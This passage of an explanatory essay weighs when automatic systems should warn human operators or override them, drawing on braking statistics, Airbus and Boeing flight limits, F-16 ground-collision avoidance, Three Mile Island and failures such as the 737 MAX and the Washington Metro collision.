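Suppose a crude machine mistakes 5% of safe courses for unsafe ones but can put the vehicle in a safe state, so F = 1. The right side of the inequality is then 0.030, below the 0.040 on the left, so overriding the operator prevents more harm than warning them. A second machine mistakes only 0.1% of safe courses for unsafe ones, but it works where no safe state exists, and F = 100. The right side is then 0.060, so warning prevents more harm, although this machine makes only a fiftieth as many false detections. Better detection of real danger would not change this result, because raising d from 0.99 to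 1 would increase the left side by only 1%.

This helps explain why a fairly simple train protection system can have final authority over the brakes, while a much more sophisticated aircraft computer perhaps should not have final authority over the flight path. For a car, F changes from moment to moment. It is close to zero on an empty road but may be as large as L when a lorry is close behind.

### Where the assumptions are weak

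Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two checks fail independently. This hardly matters for braking, because a car can detect quite reliably whether the driver is pressing the pedal. For lane changes, the computer could wrongly detect that the driver is about to move over and also wrongly register the lane as occupied, but they treat the chance of both errors happening together as negligible. If the errors have probabilities of 5% and 1% and are independent, they coincide once in 2,000 occasions. If one fault affected both checks, they could coincide as often as once in 100.

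The decision rule also assumes independence when it multiplies d by (1−c), because it treats the machine as equally good at detecting danger whether or not the driver would have heeded a warning. That is doubtful for a drunk driver at very high speed, who may fail to respond to a warning and also leave the brakes too little room.

The rates are also hard to know because they depend partly on what counts as an occasion. If a driver meets 100 relevant situations a day, an f of 0.01 means one false intervention a day, which few drivers would tolerate. Detecting the driver's mental state is even harder. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes an algorithm that used eye movements to detect when simulator drivers were doing mental arithmetic. For the four participants reported, it detected 59% to 88% of the distracted periods and raised false alarms in 5% to 17% of the other periods.

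These figures concern distraction, not the decision to intervene, but they show what the rule would require of a machine with similar error rates. The system's hit rate was at best about 13 times its false-alarm rate, compared with 99 times in the worked example. With the other values unchanged, the override would prevent more harm than the warning only if F were below about 0.85, so it would do worse even at the low value of F = 1. A practical system would have to combine this monitoring of the driver with a much more reliable check of the traffic.

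The rule also treats c and w as fixed, although false alarms change how people respond. In the worked example, only 9% of warnings are correct. Drivers would soon notice this and might start to ignore the warnings, as train drivers come to cancel a familiar horn by habit. Suppose c fell to 0.2 and w to 0.1. The left side of the rule would double to 0.079 and the override would look better, but only because false alarms had made the warning less effective. Drivers who distrust an override may also switch it off where they can, which would remove its benefit.

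Trusting the automation too much could also do harm. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that Japanese regulators feared drivers would stop watching the road if cars could avoid collisions by themselves, so carmakers there sold automatic braking as a way to reduce the damage of a collision, not to avoid one. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on it too much, because emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, too short for them to do anything else useful, and relying on it would risk their lives.

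The argument covers only the seconds when the brakes are on. A driver who expects the car to stop itself can look at a phone for the whole journey, and may gain a good deal from that. The effect on safety depends on what share of accidents the override prevents. If it prevents 99%, drivers could get into dangerous situations twice as often and still crash far less than before. If it prevents half, the same carelessness would cancel the entire benefit.

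A warning must come earlier than an override because the driver needs time to react. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so an automatic brake can wait until the vehicle is 25 m away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers another 30 m before braking, so the warning must come at 55 m. The system must therefore judge the danger from more than twice as far away to give a useful warning. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting lets the computer collect more information and make fewer false detections, but leaves the driver less time to respond. A late override can thus have a lower f than a useful warning. Even trained pilots fully follow only about half of TCAS commands, although TCAS gives them more time to respond than a car driver gets.

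Most cars with automatic braking warn the driver early, then brake late if the driver does not respond. The rule still applies to the decision to add braking to the warning, but f is now the chance that the machine is still wrong at the last moment.

### Automatic emergency braking on the road

Carmakers have sold some cars that only warn of a collision ahead and others that warn and then brake, so the two can be compared outside the simulator. An early study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that automatic braking roughly halved the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead and reduced such crashes with injuries by 56%.

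*Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) is a larger comparison from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. For trucks, the best evidence is IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), which covers about 2,000 crashes in more than two billion miles driven by 62 haulage companies.

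| Reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| Cars, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |
| Cars, serious or fatal crashes | 21% (uncertain, possibly none) | 42% |
| Large trucks | 44% | 41% |

For cars, adding automatic braking tripled the benefit. If the warning-only cars detected danger as well as those with automatic braking, the figures imply that drivers heeded only about a third of correct warnings in time (16 ÷ 49). Setting c to one third would raise the rule's left side from 0.040 to 0.066, which strengthens the case for override.

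Braking gave no extra benefit in trucks, which under the rule would mean that c was close to 1. IIHS had not expected this and suggests that it may reflect who drives trucks and how, or differences between the systems the companies used. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings. If so, the case for override depends on the operator as well as the vehicle, and better training can weaken it.

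Newer studies don't make this comparison, because so few recent cars have a warning without automatic braking. They show that automatic braking has improved. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and puts the reduction at 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models. It records only whether a car left the factory with the equipment, so cars whose owners had switched it off count as equipped.

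Later that year, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic braking reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, but serious and fatal ones by only 42%. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. Because these crashes do the most harm, an average detection rate overstates the harm that the override prevents. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only about 9%.

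The benefit also varies with the type of vehicle ahead and the driving conditions. According to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), current systems reduce rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41% and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%. The 2022 PARTS study found a reduction of 50% in daylight but 42% in the dark, and of 50% on straight roads but 34% on bends. Darkness and bends also make driving harder for people, so the system and the driver seem to fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

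Steering systems provide weaker evidence. In the November 2025 study, a warning that the car was leaving its lane had no statistically significant effect on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Adding automatic steering reduced these crashes by about 5%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by about 10%. Drivers probably switch these systems off more often than automatic braking, which would fit the resistance that Inagaki's group found in the simulator. But cars usually drift off the road because the driver has failed to steer, so the result is weak evidence about blocking a lane change that the driver has chosen.

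None of these figures directly measures the harm from false braking, and the method PARTS used in 2022 could hide it. The analysts compared how often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind, using the second number to adjust for differences in how much people drive. If false braking caused more cars to be hit from behind, the system would look better than it was. For example, if the system prevented 44% of crashes into the vehicle ahead but increased crashes from behind by 10%, the calculation would show a 49% reduction. PARTS got similar results using a different comparison crash, so any such distortion is probably small.

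The truck study also counted crashes of every kind, which provides a rougher check. Trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer crashes in total than trucks with neither system, so false braking did not outweigh the benefit. But trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer, even though they ran into the vehicle ahead about as often as trucks with automatic braking. False braking could explain some of that gap, and so could differences between the companies and their drivers.

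## Whether the operator should be able to defeat the override

Designers who let a machine override the operator must also decide whether the operator can cancel the override. Airbus airliners block certain pilot commands outright. US fighter aircraft pull up automatically, but the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. Control-room operators cannot interrupt a nuclear reactor's shutdown sequence, but they can turn off the emergency cooling that follows, as operators did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

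### Airbus and Boeing

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The manufacturer can program the computers to block any command that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and intact. According to Airbus (2023), the A320 extended this flight envelope protection to all the critical limits in 1988. In "normal law", the computers' standard mode, a pilot cannot stall the aircraft, pitch or bank it beyond fixed angles, or overload its structure.

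Aviation Today (1999) gives the Airbus limit as 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the load in level flight, although the structure has a 50% safety margin and should survive about 3.8 g. The Boeing 777 has soft limits instead. Near a limit, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but a pilot who keeps pulling can exceed 2.5 g. A guarded switch also gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft. Airways reports that the 787 and 747-8 have similar soft limits.

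Like Billings's doctrine, Boeing's stated philosophy makes the pilot the final authority (quoted in FlightDeckFriend's *Boeing versus Airbus*). Boeing departed from this philosophy in the 737 MAX, whose automatic trim two crews failed to overcome. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for the main American pilots' union, defended pilot authority on practical grounds, arguing that too much g may damage an aircraft, but less than hitting a mountain would.

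John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that hard limits keep pilots out of situations where they would need more than 2.5 g and let an average pilot get the most out of the aircraft. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back to avoid the ground, the aircraft goes to its best climbing angle, applies take-off thrust and retracts the speed brakes. Inagaki wanted this automatic retraction after the Cali crash. Lauber opposed an override button because pilots would need training to use it and nobody had data to base the training on.

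Both men cited a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, without showing the crew how much it was correcting. Inagaki calls this automation with a "poker face". Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to about 9,000 before the crew regained control. They pulled 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, but they landed safely. Lauber argued that an Airbus autopilot would have given up height to keep its speed, so the dive would never have begun. His argument addresses this case but not Rogers's wider point, because severe turbulence could upset an aircraft without such warning.

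The extra load from Rogers's button would help a fast aircraft in a steep dive but could stall a slow one near a runway. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle γ loses a height of roughly v²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g), where v is its speed, n the load in g and g the acceleration of gravity. At 250 knots in a 20-degree dive, that is about 220 feet at 2.5 g and 130 feet at 3.5 g. According to Aviation Today, only about 100 feet separates survival from death in most crashes into terrain, so a difference of 90 feet could matter. At low speed, however, the wing stalls before it can produce the load. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight needs about 190 knots to reach 2.5 g and 224 to reach 3.5 g.

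Accident statistics do not settle the dispute. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generation of airliners, but the company counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with this technology. The figure also reflects any other improvements between generations.

The hard limits also depend on working equipment. They survive any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The computers then change to "alternate law", in which pilots have to keep the aircraft's limits in mind themselves (Airbus, 2023). Airbus has made more protections available in that mode since 2020. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection. This gave the pilots full authority when they were least able to use it, and they pulled the aircraft into a stall from which they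 never recovered. All 228 people on board died.

ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, wants crews to have sole authority over the level of automation and an immediate way to undo any automatic change. An Airbus has no single switch for this, though crews can force it into alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, by shutting off some of the computers. But being able to undo automatic changes would not have helped Air France flight 447, because the computers no longer had the reliable airspeed readings they needed to protect the aircraft.

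### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16 fighters in 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine, often because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. Engineers had already tried six warning systems without changing the accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, and others found them so premature that they ignored them or switched them off.

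Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the computer uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When that path is about to touch the profile, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

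In test flights, pilots who dived at the ground from many angles did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the last point at which they could recover. The designers therefore set the system to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that point. A pilot still diving by then has almost certainly lost consciousness or does not know where the ground is, so acting late solves much of the problem of inferring intention that Inagaki and Sheridan found in lane changes.

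In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro lists three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Because preventing collisions comes last, the designers chose to let the system miss some crashes rather than have it take control from a pilot who was flying safely. In tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The pilot can cancel a recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory. The test team first wanted pilots to be able to overrule the autopilot completely. They changed their minds after finding that just 0.3 seconds of input in the wrong direction could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet. In a 60-degree dive at 500 knots, an aircraft falls about 220 feet in that time. During a recovery the system therefore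 ignores attempts to roll or yaw, but lets the pilot pull up harder. The first pilot it saved pulled harder, reaching 7 g and levelling out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither figure is dated. Counting a save also means judging what the pilot would have done in the last second, which is easy for the student Shapiro describes, who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. Other cases are less clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

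The US Navy's experience shows the danger of giving the pilot only a warning. The Navy conceded in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). It has now developed a version for its older F/A-18s that acts only when the pilot has missed every warning. Briggs (2026) reports in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that 16 of the system's 64 test flights checked only whether it would act when it should not. The Navy will install Auto GCAS on its newer F/A-18s next, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

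### Reactor protection and Three Mile Island

A reactor protection system compares readings such as pressure and temperature with preset limits. When enough independent sensors, commonly two out of four, agree that the reactor has crossed a limit, the system releases the control rods and the chain reaction stops within seconds. IEEE 603, the American engineering standard for such systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. Operators can start a shutdown by hand, but they cannot stop one halfway. Doing so could leave the plant in a condition that nobody has analysed, whereas a needless shutdown mostly results in lost electricity generation.

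Designers also assume that operators will do nothing to help for a set time after a fault begins. This is about 30 minutes in British and German practice, and was often ten minutes in older American designs. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must be safe if they do not. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (2016) adds that the design must prevent operators from undermining the protection system but must not counteract their correct actions. No design can do both perfectly, because the equipment would have to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones every time.

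A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6% of the reactor's full power. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. The valve then stuck open and coolant escaped through it. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received no signal to stay open.

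About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and reduced the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank in which a cushion of steam regulates the pressure. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the cooling system and pushing water into the tank, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

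The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence for making an override hard to cancel. But emergency cooling, unlike a shutdown, cannot continue indefinitely. Someone must eventually reduce the flow, and injecting cold water at high pressure for too long can damage the reactor vessel.

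Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar reactors to leave the high-pressure pumps on until they had run for 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point, or until the low-pressure pumps were cooling the core steadily. This compromise still let operators cancel the override, but only after checking a measurement that would have exposed the mistake made in the accident.

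### Who may cancel, by what effort and when

The decision rule for choosing between a warning and an override can be extended to the choice between a soft and a hard override. Let x be the chance that the operator cancels a correct intervention and y the chance that the operator cancels a wrong one. Using the same symbols as before, a soft override does better when

(1−u)·f·y·F > u·d·x·L

Neither this extension nor the original rule comes from a published source, and the extension assumes that cancelling a wrong intervention avoids all of its harm. With the earlier illustrative values and F = 1, the operator must be about ten times as likely to cancel a wrong intervention as a correct one. With F = 100, the operator need only be a tenth as likely. The extended rule fits the practice of making reactor shutdowns impossible to cancel, since a needless shutdown does little harm. In other systems,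 the designer has to make correct interventions hard to cancel while keeping wrong ones easy to cancel.

| System | How the operator can stop it | When | How someone can switch it off beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus limits, normal law | No direct way | Never, while normal law lasts | By shutting off some of the computers |
| Boeing 777 limits | By pulling harder | At once | With a guarded switch |
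| Auto GCAS | With a paddle switch or a 19-pound push | At once | The pilot can disable it |
| Reactor shutdown | No way | Only after completion | By bypassing sensors under set rules |
| Emergency cooling after Three Mile Island | By reducing the flow | When plant measurements allow | By closing valves or isolating pumps for maintenance |

The operator should be able to cancel an override if they may have information the machine lacks. A useful refinement is to let the operator add protection at any time but remove it only in some cases. For example, an F-16 pilot can pull harder during a recovery but cannot roll, and a reactor operator can start a shutdown but not interrupt one.

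Cancelling an override should take more effort than an operator would make by accident or habit, but it should also be what an operator who disagrees would naturally do. Inagaki describes an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed the controls forward to continue the descent, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and worked against it until the aircraft stalled. In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the pilot can cancel the recovery with a hard push. Unconscious pilots cannot push, so this option does not reduce protection in the cases where the system is most useful.

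A system could make the operator wait before cancelling an override. An aircraft's automatic recovery lasts only a few seconds, so a pilot who had to wait would be unable to cancel it. A waiting period suits a reactor better, because operators are most likely to misread an accident in its first minutes. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

After the F-16 student's recovery, his instructor did not know whether the student or the machine had pulled up until they watched the cockpit recording. Designers need to record cancellations as well as interventions. A safe flight after a cancellation suggests that the intervention was wrong, while a crash suggests that cancelling was too easy.

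A hard override offers no protection if someone can disable it unnoticed. At Three Mile Island, someone had left the valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators closed before the accident. The operators took eight minutes to notice, partly because a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. Switching off a hard override should therefore require a second person's approval, and a display should show the operator that it is off. Fighter pilots need an exception to the approval requirement because they fly alone and may meet a fault in the air.

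### Meaningful human control

Hard overrides face a moral objection as well as a practical one. If nobody can stop the machine, humans seem to have lost control of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand human control over each attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed an account in which control can be less direct. They drew on the free will theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it results from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

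Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a human to approve each action. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

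Auto GCAS supports meaningful human control. It acts on the pilot's wish not to hit the ground, but intervenes late enough to respect the pilot's reasons for flying low. Its designers and test pilots also understood its behaviour in detail. The operators at Three Mile Island had authority over the plant but lacked meaningful control, because they misunderstood its condition and so it did not respond as they intended. A hard override can therefore leave people with more meaningful control than a switch they do not know when to use.

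Critics can reply that a rule fixed in advance reflects only the reasons its designers thought of. Inagaki similarly argues that operators remain on site because designers cannot foresee every event, and operators must complete the design by adapting the system to what happens. His proposal that operators approve emergency actions beforehand has the same limit, because they can approve actions only for situations they have imagined.

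How strong this reply is depends on what the machine does. The designers of Auto GCAS did not have to foresee every way a pilot might end up diving at a mountain, because hitting it is bad in nearly every case. The exceptions, such as a forced landing, are few enough to list. Airbus's load limit is harder to defend this way, since exceeding 2.5 g is bad only because of what it may lead to, and in an emergency staying within the limit may be worse. A hard override is easier to justify when it prevents the harm itself than when it enforces a limit that usually prevents harm.

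### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an accident they had limited control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human. Her main historical examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

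The operators at Three Mile Island made the decisive mistake, and they could have left the emergency cooling pumps on. But the commission also blamed their training, the confusing control room, the manufacturer and the regulator. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had also reduced emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a reactor's core, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island before the accident. Responsibility for the accident therefore extends beyond the operators to people who understood the danger better than they did.

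A cancel switch can make this problem worse, because it lets a manufacturer claim that the operator was always in charge. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there if the pilot stops responding or someone presses a button. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, it happened near Denver in December 2025, after an aircraft lost cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's owner said they were ready to take back control if the system malfunctioned.

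The landing was safe. If it had gone wrong, investigators would have had to ask why two conscious pilots did not intervene, although the pilots might have had only seconds to recognise an error in a system that nobody had used in an emergency before. *ATM Consideration* (2026), a paper from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, raises the same question of responsibility for controllers when onboard systems take over their decisions. It is fair to blame operators for failing to cancel an override only if they had enough time, could see that the machine was wrong, and had practised taking over.

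## Cases where the machine was wrong

In five cases between 1983 and 2025, automatic equipment misread the situation or made it worse. Some operators had a switch that would have stopped the machine, and others could do nothing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The 737 MAX had a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that responded to a high angle of attack by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

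On 28 October 2018, engineers replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, according to the Indonesian final report as quoted in *Boeing 737 MAX*, a paper critical of the investigation. The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning. The preliminary *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) by KNKT, Indonesia's investigators, records that the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds after the crew retracted the flaps. The pilots trimmed the nose back up with electric switches on their control columns. The automatic movement stopped when they extended the flaps and resumed when they retracted them two and a half minutes later. MCAS, the automatic system, and the pilots then moved the stabiliser in opposite directions for almost six and a half minutes, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

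In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) explains why the pilots' corrections did not last. Whenever a pilot released the trim switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still read high. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum movement per command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

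Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On the Lion Air flight, a stall warning was shaking the captain's control column, and the instruments disagreed so badly that the captain told the controller he could not determine his altitude. Two switches between the pilots would have cut power to the stabiliser motor, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

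After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that crews should use the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed seconds after take-off and soon read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read 15.3. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the official report, describes what followed. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units on the trim scale, and a second activation took it to 0.4. The pilots trimmed it back only to 2.3 before apparently cutting power to the electric trim. With the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft accelerated past its limit of 340 knots, and turning the trim wheel by hand would have taken too much force and time. The crew must then have restored the power, since two brief electric inputs moved the stabiliser slightly. MCAS pushed the nose down again,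 and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names MCAS as the only probable cause. American and French investigators objected that the crew had used too little electric trim and left the thrust too high, and that they could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also concluded that the sensor had lost its vane in an impact, most likely with a bird. Even if the objectors are right about the crew, this does little to defend the design, because safe flight with the original MCAS depended on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The FAA's review required that safe flight not depend on this after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

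### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its computers allowed the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers, panels that cut the wing's lift after landing, to work only when the aircraft was on the ground. This was meant to prevent them from deploying in flight, as a reverser did in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's computers treated the aircraft as landed when each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels on both sides were turning at 72 knots or more.

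The crew had heard a report of wind shear, so they approached faster than usual and touched down with the right wing low to counter an expected crosswind. The wind had become a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the left gear carried no weight, and its wheels were not turning. The pilots knew they were on the runway, but they could not force the spoilers or reversers to deploy. In those nine seconds the aircraft used up more than a third of the runway that remained after the first touchdown. It ran off the end at about 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

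The Polish investigators concluded that the crew's decisions about the wind caused the accident, and that limits on the braking systems had affected the crew's actions. The computers were therefore only partly to blame. They followed their specification exactly, but it did not allow for an aircraft that stayed on one set of wheels for nine seconds.

### The Washington Metro collision

The Washington Metro divides its track into sections and detects trains with an electrical circuit in each. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver, and a train's wheels divert it, so the system treats a section with no signal as occupied. A dead transmitter or a broken wire also removes the signal, which stops the next train needlessly but safely. This design is safe as long as no fault can create a signal.

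In June 2009, technicians replaced part of a train-detection circuit near Fort Totten station and had to raise its transmitter power from 30% to 55%. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter then became strong enough to leak through the equipment racks into the receiver, where it imitated the signal from the rails. For five days the circuit missed almost every train. A missed train received no speed command and began to brake, but its momentum normally carried it into the next section, where the equipment detected it again.

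On 22 June, a train in heavy traffic entered the section at about 25 mph, below the 45 mph the system allowed, and stopped inside it. The system then commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph. That train hit the stationary one 48 seconds later. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

The train's operator pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB found that she had too little time to stop once the stationary train came into full view. Her own train had just stopped and restarted automatically, as trains often did at rush hour, so she had no reason to suspect a fault. Control centre staff could not have warned her either. Their system produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and those from the faulty circuit cleared automatically.

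This collision counts against the argument that automatic train protection (ATP) is simple enough to trust with final authority, because the part that failed was the one that kept trains apart. Manual driving would not have restored the protection, since the same circuits set the speed limit in both modes. The operator of the stationary train was driving manually. Checking where trains had recently been could have helped. The software kept no such record and calculated speeds from the current state of each circuit, so a train could disappear from its data in one section without appearing in the next.

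### The Soviet false warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received satellite data indicating that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines but had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

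The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published an investigation. In the 1990s, Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, confirmed the false alarm and Petrov's part in it. The account of Petrov's reasoning comes from his own interviews. He said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false.

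People disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single system could have led to a launch, because commanders needed confirmation from several sources. If so, Petrov's superiors would probably have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack. Others point out that relations were very tense after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that month, and that the leadership would have had only minutes to decide. In either case, the satellite system could only issue warnings, which Petrov could reject, and he did not have the authority to launch anything himself.

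### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, whose expert panel investigated the blackout, describes it as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

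Power stations and solar plants have automatic protection that disconnects them when the voltage is high enough to damage their equipment. When a plant disconnects, the voltage on the rest of the grid often rises. The plant may have been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but strongly affects voltage. The lines it was feeding also carry less load, which raises their voltage. The rise can then trigger the protection at the next plant.

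In ENTSO-E's account, the final sequence began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation, including wind and solar plants, disconnected near Granada. The grid collapsed 27 seconds later. As generation disconnected, other automatic equipment cut off customers, which is the correct response to a power shortage but tends to raise the voltage further. During the previous half hour, operators had seen oscillations on the grid and acted to damp them, but some of their measures also raised the voltage. Once the disconnections began, they had no time to do anything useful and no way to keep the plants connected.

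Most of this equipment probably did what its owners had set it to do. But World Game Workshop's summary, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, says that many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage at their own terminals, even when the voltage on the transmission grid was within limits. The expert panel did not blame automatic protection alone. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that ENTSO-E found the Iberian system unable to control excessive voltage, and ENTSO-E's remedies include stronger operating practices, better monitoring and closer data exchange.

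### Conditions under which overrides fail

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no case clearly has them all.

| Condition | 737 MAX | Warsaw | Washington Metro | Soviet warning | Iberia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single sensor, or a single kind | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
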